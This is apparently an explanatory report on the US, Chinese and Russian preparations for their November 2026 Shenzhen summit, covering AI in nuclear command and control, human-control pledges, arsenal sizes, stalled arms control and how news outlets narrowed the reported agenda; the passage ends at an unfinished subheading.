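# The US, Chinese and Russian talks on AI and nuclear weapons before the November 2026 APEC summit

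## Nuclear command, AI and the three powers at Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States held their first three-way meeting, in the Chinese city of Shenzhen during the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Their officials had spent several weeks working out the agenda. About a week before the meeting, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, quoted an unnamed source who said the talks were concentrating on subjects where agreement was possible, particularly the role of artificial intelligence in nuclear command and control. According to Sputnik's *媒体：中俄美试图就核领域使用AI问题达成协议* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of that story, working groups had discussed both AI in critical weapon systems and a joint statement against nuclear war. The leaders produced only the joint statement. Their declaration, published in full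 in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, one on nuclear risk, and does not mention AI.

### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends the order. Americans usually add "communications" to the name and shorten it to NC3. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) counts over 250 components in the US system, among them satellites, radars, airborne command posts, undersea cables and ordinary phone lines. Engineers added these over some seventy years without an overall design.

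The US military holds the system to what it calls the "always/never" requirement. Crews must always be able to carry out a launch the president orders, even after nuclear explosions have wrecked part of the network. No weapon may ever go off by accident or without the president's authority. These demands conflict because a check that helps prevent an accidental launch can also delay an intended one.

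The easiest way to see how the parts work together is to follow a single warning. Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer who became a researcher and campaigner, did this in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) for a Russian missile attack on the United States, counting the minutes from the Russian launch.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A US infrared satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust and sends the data to several warning centers |
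| 4 | Warning crews report their first level of confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president and call advisers into an emergency conference |
| 9 to 10 | The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight, and computers update the predicted targets |
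| 10 to 17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president tells the Pentagon war room which option to execute and proves their identity with a code |
| 18 to 20 | The war room sends the launch order to submarines, missile silos and bombers |
| 20 to 22 | Crews authenticate the order, target the missiles and unlock them |
| 22 to 27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
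| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |
| 35 to 40 | US submarines begin to launch |
| 50 to 60 | US warheads strike Russia |

The president has about eight minutes of this, one for the briefing and at most seven for the decision. At the briefing, in minute nine, only satellites have detected anything, and the radar data arrives while the president is already deliberating. Both the United States and Russia rely on two independent methods of detection to confirm an attack before they authorize retaliation, a rule known as dual phenomenology. If a satellite mistakes something else for rocket exhaust, the radars should not confirm an attack, but in Blair's schedule the radar data may arrive as late as minute 15.

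The president would have little time to decide, mainly because the missile silos and the command network are vulnerable. The United States keeps the option of firing its land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them in their silos, a policy called "launch under attack." Submarines at sea face no such deadline, and in Blair's schedule they fire only after the first Russian warheads have landed. According to NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear threats, a new president learns at the first nuclear briefing that nobody can cancel a launch order after it has gone out, even if the warning proves false.

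A missile from a submarine close to the US coast can arrive in 15 minutes rather than 30, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. The procedure as written still leaves time for every step, but it can go less smoothly in practice. According to Blair's footnotes, senior advisers sometimes fail to join the emergency conference in time, both in exercises and in real events. Blair also knew personally of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

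Much less is publicly known about the other two chains. The best figures for China come from a 2025 US Defense Department report. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), quotes it at length. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command center within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then probably corroborate it. If the Pentagon is right, China is building a warning system that works much like the American and Russian ones. But China is thought to store the great majority of its warheads apart from their launchers, so most of its weapons would require a slow physical step between order and launch that the American table lacks.

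### Who may give the order

In the United States, only the president may authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) traces this authority to the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The president may consult military advisers but does not need their agreement, and once the president gives the order, they must transmit it and carry it out. During the Cold War, however, successive presidents gave some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch nuclear weapons, as Blair (2014) recounts from declassified papers.

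Russia's president also has the ultimate authority to order a nuclear strike. Officers from a small classified unit stay near Vladimir Putin around the clock to link him with the military and pass on his order, Russian Life (2025) reports. Their best-known equipment is the Cheget, or "nuclear briefcase," a terminal of the automated command system Kazbek. But a final decision to launch requires coordination with the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff, according to CENJOWS (2026), an Indian military think tank. It is unclear from the outside whether either could stop an order.

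China has disclosed the least. Its nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, the country's highest military body, which Xi Jinping chairs. The government has not said publicly whether Xi can order a launch alone or needs the commission's consent. So the three leaders are referring to rather different command arrangements when they talk about keeping a human in charge.

### What AI and human control mean here

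"AI" in this field covers programs that are a generation or more apart. The older kind is pattern-recognition software, which might compare a flash of infrared light with the known signatures of rocket exhaust and return a classification and a score. The newer kind is large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from vast amounts of text and can summarize a stack of intelligence reports or draft a list of options. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank where Cortino and Murphy work, says the older kind has been integral to nuclear weapons operations for decades and that the newer models create unforeseen possibilities.

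It is hard to say how widely the newer models are used in nuclear command, because all nuclear-armed states keep these systems secret. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI now contributes to many of them. They add that the usual assumption is that AI is used mainly in supporting roles such as maintenance and training, and not for launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis. That assumption deserves only limited confidence because the programs are secret.

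The most important distinction for the rest of the story is between software that informs a decision and software that makes it. The first kind, called decision support, sorts information or proposes options for a person. It could be used in almost every row of the table above, including to classify the exhaust at minute one, to help set the confidence level at minute four, and to help prepare the options the president hears at minute nine. The second kind would replace the person who chooses at minute 17 whether to launch. The nearest historical case is from the Soviet Union, which refused to give commanders launch authority in advance and instead built what Blair describes as a "dead hand" apparatus that automated retaliation.

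Human control is the requirement that a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons. What else it requires is disputed. Writers on autonomous weapons often use "human in the loop" to mean that a human is the responsible decision-maker whenever a weapon uses lethal force. According to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*, a senior US defense official told The Washington Post in February 2026 that keeping a human in the loop remained the Pentagon's policy for nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, jointly endorsed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Cortino and Murphy point out that no law requires any nuclear-armed state to maintain such control.

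Read literally, the 2024 wording covers minute 17 but nothing before it, so a government could keep such a promise even if software wrote the entire briefing at minute nine.

### The three arsenals

The three states differ greatly in how many nuclear weapons their leaders could launch. In their estimates for January 2026, Kristensen and Korda separate warheads that are ready or nearly ready for use from those in storage and those awaiting dismantlement.

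| | Deployed | Stored | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 586 | none | 620 |

"Deployed" here means placed on missiles or held at bases with operational forces. Stored warheads would need some preparation before use, such as installing components or loading them onto a launcher. Together the three countries own about 91 percent of the world's 12,187 warheads.

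China has roughly an eighth as many nuclear warheads as the United States in total and about a fiftieth as many deployed, though even that may be too high. The estimate of 34 deployed Chinese warheads rests partly on US intelligence reports and private remarks by American officials, and Kristensen and Korda consider it considerably uncertain. Estimates for Russia also differ. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's usable stockpile, meaning deployed and stored warheads together, at about 4,600, while SIPRI thinks it is closer to 4,400. Such gaps will probably widen now that New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, has expired and no longer provides official data.

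The warheads that matter most for the risk of a hurried mistake are those that could be launched within minutes. SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China may only occasionally have put some of its own on high alert. However, its arsenal is growing faster than any other country's, and it already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. If China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it would still have only about a quarter of the current Russian or American stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

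### Summits, declarations and treaties

APEC is a forum on trade and economic cooperation, not nuclear weapons, and its 21 members around the Pacific include the United States, China and Russia. Leaders already attending its summit can meet on the sidelines without arranging a state visit, and they can agree to do so at short notice. *Trump-Xi-Putin trilateral meeting at APEC* (2026), an article from 14 November, reports that the White House had just confirmed the three-way meeting, which took place five days later.

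Officials prepare such a meeting by negotiating an agenda, which lists the subjects, and a protocol, which covers arrangements such as who attends, the order of speakers and which documents come out at the end. Putting a subject on the agenda commits the participants only to discussing it, and it can be dropped at any point before the leaders meet.

If the leaders want a visible result from their talks, the quickest option is a political declaration, a public promise by governments that is not legally binding. The Shenzhen text is one. Putin said that it set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). His description fits political declarations generally. A government that breaks one risks, at most, damage to its reputation.

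A treaty binds its parties under international law, and in the United States it normally needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. New START, which Washington and Moscow signed in 2010, capped the strategic warheads each side could deploy and required both to exchange data and accept inspections. The two governments took about a year to negotiate it, using decades of earlier treaties as models. The Shenzhen talks involved three governments, their officials had a few weeks to prepare, and no government had ever written a treaty on AI in nuclear command.

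## Why Washington wanted Russia and China at one table

Donald Trump has wanted an agreement on nuclear warheads with both Russia and China since his first term. China has refused to negotiate limits since 2019. The officials who prepared the Shenzhen meeting therefore faced a seven-year-old dispute over who should cut their arsenals and by how much, and AI was one of the few nuclear subjects outside it.

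### The first attempt

The first Trump administration regarded two-party treaties with Moscow as a Cold War leftover, and in 2019 it proposed including China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that China "will not participate in any negotiation for a trilateral nuclear disarmament agreement." Wu (2019) pointed out that China had about 290 warheads, compared with 3,800 in the American stockpile and 4,350 in the Russian one.

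Washington kept asking China to join its arms control talks with Russia. In June 2020 Trump's arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, met Russian officials in Vienna and posted a photograph of the table, with Chinese flags in front of empty seats. Fu Cong, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, replied "What an odd scene," according to Arms Control Association's *No Progress Toward Extending New START*. In July Fu said China would be "happy to participate the next day" if the United States cut its nuclear arsenal to China's level, but added that he knew this would not happen. The State Department welcomed this as a commitment to negotiate. Beijing rejected that reading within a day, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet*.

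By August the administration had stopped insisting that China join at once. *U.S. Modifies Arms Control Aims with Russia* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reported that the administration now wanted a politically binding framework with Russia that covered every warhead and that China could join later. Billingslea hoped Putin would bring Beijing along, but Moscow declined to press China, and the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, complained that Washington had never put its demands in writing. In the autumn the Americans pursued a freeze on US and Russian warheads, again in a form they could later extend to China. Trump left office without a deal, and in early 2021 Joe Biden and Putin extended New START for five years.

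Fu had accused the United States of using China's absence as "a ploy" to create a pretext for leaving New START. The suspicion was reasonable in July 2020, when Washington was tying an extension to conditions that Russia had already rejected. But Washington later sought a freeze with Russia alone, which is evidence against the accusation.

### The end of New START

The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads on 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. It did not limit stored warheads or shorter-range "tactical" ones. It also counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry, which is one reason independent estimates of deployed warheads are higher than 1,550.

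New START allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year at the other's nuclear sites. The pandemic stopped these visits in 2020, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in 2023. By the time it expired, neither side had inspected the other for almost six years, and each relied on its own intelligence to judge whether the other was keeping to the limits. In January 2025, the US government judged that Russia may have exceeded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads during 2024, according to *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START*, an analysis from Stanford University's CISAC.

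In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for one year after the treaty expired, provided the United States did the same and avoided steps that would upset "the existing balance of deterrence" (Meduza, 2025). In October Trump said this "sounds like a good idea to me." In January he told The New York Times, "If it expires, it expires. We'll just do a better agreement," and suggested that "a couple of other players" should be involved. Kimball (2026), in *Trump on New START*, noted that the administration had not yet set out a strategy for negotiating with Russia or for bringing China in.

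New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal American answer. Hours later Trump posted that American and Russian experts should instead work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty." He called New START "badly negotiated" and said it "is being grossly violated" (DW, 2026). Negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement, which the Kremlin confirmed but Washington did not. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) quotes Lavrov telling the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. So both arsenals could have stayed about the same size, but neither government was obliged to keep them that way.

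### "Denuclearization"

In his second term Trump began calling his goal "denuclearization," a word diplomats normally use for disarming North Korea. In February 2025 he outlined plans for talks with Putin and Xi on limiting all three arsenals, according to ThePrint's *Trump pushes denuclearisation talks with Russia, China* (2025). Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) reports that he raised a three-way cap on warheads with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 and told reporters he had received a "very positive response." In September he again told Xi that he supported three-way talks. Yet in October 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), a report from Sputnik's Chinese service, said China still firmly refused any discussion that might limit its build-up. Xi may have been more open in private than his officials were in public, but it seems likelier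 that Trump mistook politeness for agreement, since China's public position had not changed.

Washington's goal also kept changing. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, Trump floated the idea of everyone giving up nuclear weapons. His spokesperson spoke of reducing their number, and Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, spoke of limiting the build-up. *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi* (Höller, 2026) reported that the American push for reductions had surprised many observers. Beijing and Moscow were noncommittal. According to *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026), Beijing's announcement of the meeting left out arms control, and the Kremlin called the subject urgent without suggesting that talks would start in Shenzhen.

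### Three cases that do not fit together

The United States argues that it must deter Russia and China at the same time. In its view, a treaty with Russia alone caps American forces at a size meant to deter only Russia and leaves China free to expand its arsenal. DiNanno told a disarmament conference in Geneva in February that a treaty with only one nuclear power is "simply inappropriate in 2026 and going forward" (Japan Today, 2026).

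Washington has good reason to worry about China's nuclear buildup. China's stockpile has more than doubled since 2019, to about 620 warheads, and Washington expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. But this does not justify letting the limits with Russia lapse so quickly. Putin offered to keep them for one year. To reach 1,000 warheads in four years, China would have to add about 95 a year, and the United States has 1,930 warheads in storage that New START never limited. Trump himself said in January that he "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese."

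Russia's lead in tactical weapons was another reason to hesitate. DiNanno called it an "intolerable disadvantage," and Putin's offer would not have reduced it. But Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that without limits Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the Americans could. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, favored accepting the offer if Russia agreed to further negotiations. The case for accepting seems stronger, since a year of limits would have done Washington little harm and left time to approach China.

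China says the United States and Russia, which have the two largest arsenals, must cut theirs first. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the two countries bear "special and primary responsibilities" and that deep cuts by both would create the conditions for others to join. The size of the arsenals supports this position, since the United States and Russia together have about 86 percent of the world's warheads and China has about 5 percent.

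But China's nuclear buildup is weakening the argument. Excluding retired warheads, the American stockpile was 13 times the size of China's in 2019 and is now about six times as large. Beijing also has not said how far the others must cut before it would join. Fu gave the only clear threshold, parity with China, and he believed nobody would meet it.

Russia would prefer to deal with the United States alone. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired general who once ran the Russian Defense Ministry's treaty office, told Averre that New START was "the ideal" and that arms control should be "an agreement between equals." He argued that if Trump wants China included, Britain, France, India and Pakistan should join too. Moscow has demanded that Britain and France be included since at least 2020. Russia says it has to deter both countries as well as the United States, and it has no comparable quarrel with China.

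Americans sometimes treat this demand as a way of avoiding talks, and it may partly be one, but Washington's own reasoning makes it hard to reject. Britain and France have roughly 500 warheads between them, not far short of China's 620. If American planners need to count China's warheads, Russian planners can argue that they need to count those of two NATO members. It is hard to decide where to stop, though, because each added government would want another opponent's weapons counted. China's planners consider India as well as the United States, and India's consider Pakistan.

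### What each formula would cost

None of the three governments has published a proposed limit. The table shows what some simple formulas would require, using SIPRI's January 2026 estimates of deployed and stored warheads combined.

| Formula | United States (3,700) | Russia (4,400) | China (620) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling of 620 | Gives up 3,080 | Gives up 3,780 | No change |
| Equal ceiling of 1,000 | Gives up 2,700 | Gives up 3,400 | May add 380 |
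| Equal ceiling of 3,700 | No change | Gives up 700 | May add 3,080 |
| Everyone cuts by half | Gives up 1,850 | Gives up 2,200 | Gives up 310 |
| Freeze | No change | No change | No change, but forgoes growth |

An equal ceiling on warheads would work badly whether it was low or high. A low ceiling would require the United States and Russia to scrap more than four-fifths of their usable warheads, while a high one would permit China to multiply its arsenal by six. Robert Gates, a former US defense secretary, said in 2020 that an agreement on equal numbers would have to authorize China to build "dramatically more." Adding China to New START would also have left it room to build, because the treaty allowed 1,550 deployed warheads and China has perhaps 34.

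Equal percentage cuts would preserve the ratios that China objects to. If all three countries halved their arsenals, China would have about 310 warheads, close to its total when Trump first asked it to join talks, and the United States would still have six times as many.

A freeze would be easiest for Washington and Moscow, because neither would have to dismantle anything. China would have to give up the growth the Pentagon expects and agree to stay far behind them permanently. It would presumably want something in return, and on the morning of the Shenzhen meeting Trump said that China had asked for an American cut of 2,000 weapons. That would leave the United States with 1,700 usable warheads, 2.7 times China's current stockpile.

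Different limits for each country could in theory solve the problem, but the governments would then have to agree on how much inequality is fair. Gottemoeller suggested to Averre that the leaders postpone setting limits and agree on a broad framework committing them to pursue disarmament talks, with no ceilings or timetable. She thought even this would be a real step for China.

### The quarrels of 2026

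Trump's Golden Dome, a planned missile defense shield with interceptors on the ground and in space, made matters worse. In a joint statement on 20 May 2026, a week after Trump's visit to Beijing, Xi and Putin called the plan a threat to strategic stability and criticized Washington for letting New START expire. They also called American nuclear policy "irresponsible", according to Dawn's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US on nuclear, security issues* (2026). They had made much the same complaint about missile defense in Moscow a year earlier.

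An American missile shield matters more to a country with a smaller arsenal. Suppose an American first strike destroyed nine-tenths of each country's usable warheads, leaving Russia with 440 and China with 62. A shield that could stop 60 warheads would block about a seventh of Russia's retaliation and nearly all of China's. A government that fears this has reason to build more warheads and little reason to accept a cap while the shield is excluded from the negotiation. In 2020 Billingslea said that American missile defenses were not up for negotiation. Gottemoeller expects both Russia and China to raise them in any future talks.

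The second quarrel was about nuclear testing. In February 2026 DiNanno accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020, the first time Washington had directly accused it of breaking its obligations under the 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. China called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. Trump had lent that reply some support in October 2025, when he announced that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

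The public evidence does not settle whether China conducted a nuclear test. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the test ban organization's network recorded two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart. The network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more, but these events were far below that level, so the organization could not determine their cause. The article also reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal from the region of China's Lop Nur test site that was consistent with either an explosion or an earthquake, so it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

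DiNanno alleged that China had muffled its tests by setting them off in large underground cavities. A 2012 National Academies of Sciences report, which Liang cites, found that this could reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40 in rock like that at Lop Nur. A 400-ton test would then look like one of 10 to 20 tons. Muffling is therefore physically possible, but the evidence would be weak whether or not the accusation is true. An on-site inspection might help, but the treaty allows one only after it enters into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

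American and Chinese officials discussed the accusation in private. They met during 2026 on the sidelines of meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, according to Говорит Москва's *WSJ*, a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal story. The summary says they discussed risk reduction and new verification methods but were not negotiating an arms control agreement. CNN reported that China had proposed mutual visits to nuclear laboratories, which senior Chinese officials denied.

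In the week of 5 October, officials of the five nuclear powers recognized by the Nonproliferation Treaty (the US, China, Russia, Britain and France) held unpublicized talks in New York. On 8 October Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, repeated the testing charge at a public event there. The US mission, announcing the event, called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty." The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that diplomats found Yeaw's presentation "confrontational" and describes the prospects for further talks on testing as unclear.

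Useful contacts had proved easy to break off. In November 2023 senior American and Chinese officials met in Washington to discuss nuclear arms control, but China declined to hold another meeting, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In February 2026 Beijing reportedly warned that a new arms sale to Taiwan could derail Trump's visit. Washington had likewise ended its strategic stability talks with Moscow after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

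### Why AI looked easier

Governments can make a promise about AI without giving up any warheads. One with 34 deployed warheads can promise that a person will decide on their use as readily as one with 1,770, so they don't need to negotiate a ratio. In 2020 China said it was ready to discuss nuclear risk reduction among the five powers, even while it refused to negotiate cuts, and AI is part of that subject. In 2024 China and the United States jointly endorsed human control over nuclear use.

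Russia's demand about Britain and France also loses much of its force here. In 2022 those two countries and the United States committed themselves to human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, wording that the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* quotes. Russia would therefore have little reason to object that a similar promise between Washington, Moscow and Beijing didn't cover Britain and France.

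Trump also stood to benefit, because he wanted a nuclear result from Shenzhen and a statement on AI could provide one without an agreement on Golden Dome, Taiwan or the alleged test.

That convenience is also the main reason for suspicion. Three presidents could announce a nuclear agreement and take credit for it without changing any number in the table above. If each side promised only what it already said it was doing, the agreement would require nothing new from any of them. Governments under pressure to disarm could also point to their dialogue on AI as evidence of good faith.

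Still, a statement on AI in November 2026 would have taken little away from negotiations on nuclear limits, because none were under way. China was refusing to discuss limits, and Washington had let the Russian offer lapse without a formal answer. The risk of AI talks displacing talks on limits would come later, if the three governments kept meeting about AI while China added about 95 warheads a year and the United States and Russia began loading stored warheads back onto their missiles.

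## How the agenda was negotiated, October to November 2026

In October and early November, US, Chinese and Russian officials prepared for a meeting whose subject they had not settled. In public they spoke mostly about nuclear disarmament, which China refused to negotiate, and about whether the leaders would meet. The idea that AI in nuclear command might be the meeting's main result came from an 11 November newspaper report based on unnamed sources.

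### A meeting in search of a subject

On 10 September, Russian officials were already commenting on the chances of a three-way meeting in Shenzhen, according to headlines on Vesti, a Russian state broadcaster's website. In October, Trump said he was open to arms control talks with Xi and Putin that would focus on nuclear weapons. China's Foreign Ministry said the same month that asking China to join three-way disarmament negotiations "at this stage" would be "neither fair, reasonable nor realistic," as Brunnstrom and Bu reported for Reuters in *China’s foreign minister says call with Rubio was ‘positive and constructive’* (2026). The ministry was refusing to negotiate cuts, but Xi could still attend a meeting where Trump raised them.

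Russia had its own preferences for the agenda. On 23 October Andrey Rudenko, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said that it must not be one-sided. He presumably meant that the leaders should not spend the whole meeting on Trump's nuclear plans. Putin had suggested using the meeting to discuss ending the war in Ukraine, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Brunnstrom and Bu cite. On 3 November the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the three governments might soon agree to hold the meeting.

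Between 1 and 12 November, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokespeople took five questions about the meeting and gave the same reply each time, that China was "in communication with relevant parties." The reply neither confirmed the meeting nor named a subject. The count comes from *World eyes on key topics, potential trilateral talks at APEC meeting* (Li and Li, 2026), an article in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper.

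American officials said more in public. On 8 November Trump said he thought he would meet Xi and Putin in Shenzhen and discuss denuclearization and ending the war in Iran. Two days later Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that Trump wanted the meeting to happen and that "we think it should be possible," according to The Straits Times' *China’s foreign minister says call with US’ Rubio was ‘positive and constructive’* (2026). The same day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would advance a new dialogue on AI, but Russia was not part of that dialogue.

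### The report of 11 November

Eight days before the meeting, the South China Morning Post reported, citing sources, that the three governments had spent several weeks trying to agree on an agenda and protocol. The negotiations might produce a commitment to control AI in nuclear arsenals, as one part of a broad program on global governance. InoSMI, a Russian site that translates foreign journalism, published the report in Russian on 12 November, crediting Khushboo Razdan and three colleagues.

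| Status | Subject | What the sources said |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside | War in Ukraine | Mostly off the agenda |
| Set aside | Nuclear disarmament of the Korean Peninsula | Mostly off the agenda |
| Kept | AI in nuclear command and control | The main example of a subject where the three might agree; working groups had discussed AI in critical weapon systems |
| Kept | Statement against nuclear war | Working groups had discussed a possible joint text |
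| Contested | Three-way nuclear arms control | Washington was pressing for it, and Beijing had long refused |
| Contested | Nuclear transparency | Beijing had offered a discussion of this instead |

One source said the first two subjects had dropped out because China thought Washington and Moscow should deal with Ukraine directly, and Washington and Pyongyang with Korea. There were already separate talks on Ukraine. On the day the report came out, the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti wrote that Russian, American and Ukrainian negotiators were about to resume them in Abu Dhabi.

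But Trump and Putin apparently did plan to discuss the war in Ukraine, and it would have been strange for them to meet without doing so. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin meet without breakthroughs* (2026), published the day after the meeting, lists the wars in Ukraine and Iran on the agenda, along with the dangers of the three nuclear arsenals. Either the sources were wrong about Ukraine or the agenda changed in the last eight days before the meeting, and the word "mostly" allows for both.

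China's offer to discuss transparency deserves more attention than it got. China has disclosed less about its nuclear forces than the United States or Russia, so it could offer more openness in a trade. The source said the offer might be a simpler alternative to full talks on strategic stability, and that Beijing saw success on nuclear and strategic questions as a way to steady its whole relationship with Washington. That aim would explain why China offered anything while refusing to discuss limits.

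The significance of the offer depends on what "transparency" meant. It could have meant discussing policy, such as China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, which would be no concession because Beijing already repeats that pledge constantly. It could also have meant declaring how many warheads China has deployed. That would be a larger concession than most promises about AI, because outside estimates of the number rest on little evidence. The newspaper gave no details that would settle this. The laboratory visits that CNN reported, and that Chinese officials denied proposing, would fit a more substantial offer.

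### An easy win, for two of the three

The source who described China's offer apparently also gave the story's most optimistic assessment, saying that AI in nuclear command had become a safe if well-worn subject on which a result would be easy to achieve and would fit existing policy.

This view had some merit, because China and the United States had both endorsed human control over nuclear use in 2024 and could repeat that position without conceding anything new. The reporters also pointed to the United Nations General Assembly, where the three countries have sometimes co-sponsored the same draft resolutions on governing AI. In 2024 the United States led a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and China led one on helping countries build AI capacity, which Russia supported. Those resolutions are a poor precedent because they cover only non-military AI.

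Russia was the difficulty, because it had not openly backed the position that the United States and China shared, as the same report later acknowledged. The source seems to have known China's thinking well, since three of the points credited to this person concern what China wanted. Nothing in the report shows similar knowledge of Russia's thinking. The source called an agreement easy, but it needed all three governments, and this person may have been able to speak only for China.

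The reporters also interviewed Heather Williams, a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She thought the leaders might reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." All three countries had already endorsed that statement in 2022 as permanent members of the UN Security Council, but she said the phrase carries great weight among nuclear specialists. She also mentioned advance notice of missile launches and some understanding on human control of nuclear weapons.

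The unnamed source thought a result on AI would be easiest, while Williams considered launch notices the most achievable of the substantive results. She was judging as an outside expert what the governments could accept, so her view is not evidence of what they had discussed. Two days earlier, in *Trilateral “Denuclearization”* (2026), she had advised Washington to use the talks to promote transparency and prepare for three-way arms control. Her advice was consistent with the Chinese offer, at least on transparency.

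She also said Trump remained determined to work with China and Russia on "superintelligence," meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and he and Xi had discussed it in September. That is a different subject from nuclear command, so an official who told a reporter that AI was on the agenda could have meant either, or the new dialogue that Bessent had announced the day before.

### How the story shrank to AI

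The newspaper first narrowed the agenda in its own headline, which described China, Russia and the United States as trying to settle an AI nuclear agenda in time for the summit. The article described a broad agenda that included AI. At least six Russian and South Korean outlets then published their own versions of the story on 11 November, five of them within four hours of one another.

Most outlets repeated the headline of the South China Morning Post (SCMP) report but left out its wider scope. Izvestia and Vedomosti both announced talks on an agenda for AI in the "nuclear sphere." Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) gave an agreement on AI as the purpose of the talks, although the original report had treated it as one possible result. It also dropped the word "mostly," and so presented Ukraine and North Korea as entirely off the list.

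The working groups had discussed a joint statement against nuclear war. The South Korean headline *‘AI핵무기’ 주요 의제로…미·중·러, APEC서 공동성명 조율 중* (김, 2026) mentions AI in nuclear weapons alongside a joint statement, so a reader would naturally assume that the statement was about AI.

Sputnik's Chinese-language version contained two vocabulary errors. Its first sentence said the three governments were coordinating on the use of AI in 核能领域, the field of nuclear energy. This error probably came from the Russian phrase "nuclear sphere," which can cover both weapons and reactors. The text later referred correctly to nuclear arsenals. For "protocol," meaning the arrangements for a meeting, Sputnik's editors used 议定书, the word for a protocol that governments sign, such as the Kyoto Protocol. Someone who read only the opening lines could have concluded that the three governments were drafting a legal text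 on AI in nuclear power.

InoSMI gave its translation the boldest headline, promising a "historic treaty" and describing Russia and the United States as deciding the fate of AI in nuclear arsenals. The headline omitted China, the host country, and presented a list of subjects still under negotiation as a treaty.

Vesti published the best of the short versions. Its headline was also about AI, but the text still included both the American push for arms control and the Chinese offer on transparency.

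This repetition made the AI item look better supported than it was. Anyone searching the news on 12 November would have found headlines in several languages that all relied on the same few unnamed people. Kommersant and Sputnik added remarks by named officials, but none of them was about AI. Sputnik noted that Peskov had said earlier in the week that the three capitals were exchanging views on the agenda. Kommersant reported Rubio as saying that Trump planned to discuss nuclear weapons with the other two leaders, and Peskov as saying that Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but that the Chinese authorities opposed putting it on the agenda.

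Peskov's remark about China still supports what the unnamed sources said about the quarrel over arms control, and it comes from a named official of a participating government. That disagreement is therefore the best-confirmed part of the South China Morning Post's report. The remark also carried no risk for Russia, because as long as China refused, Moscow could declare itself ready for disarmament talks without having to hold them.

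### One phone call, two accounts

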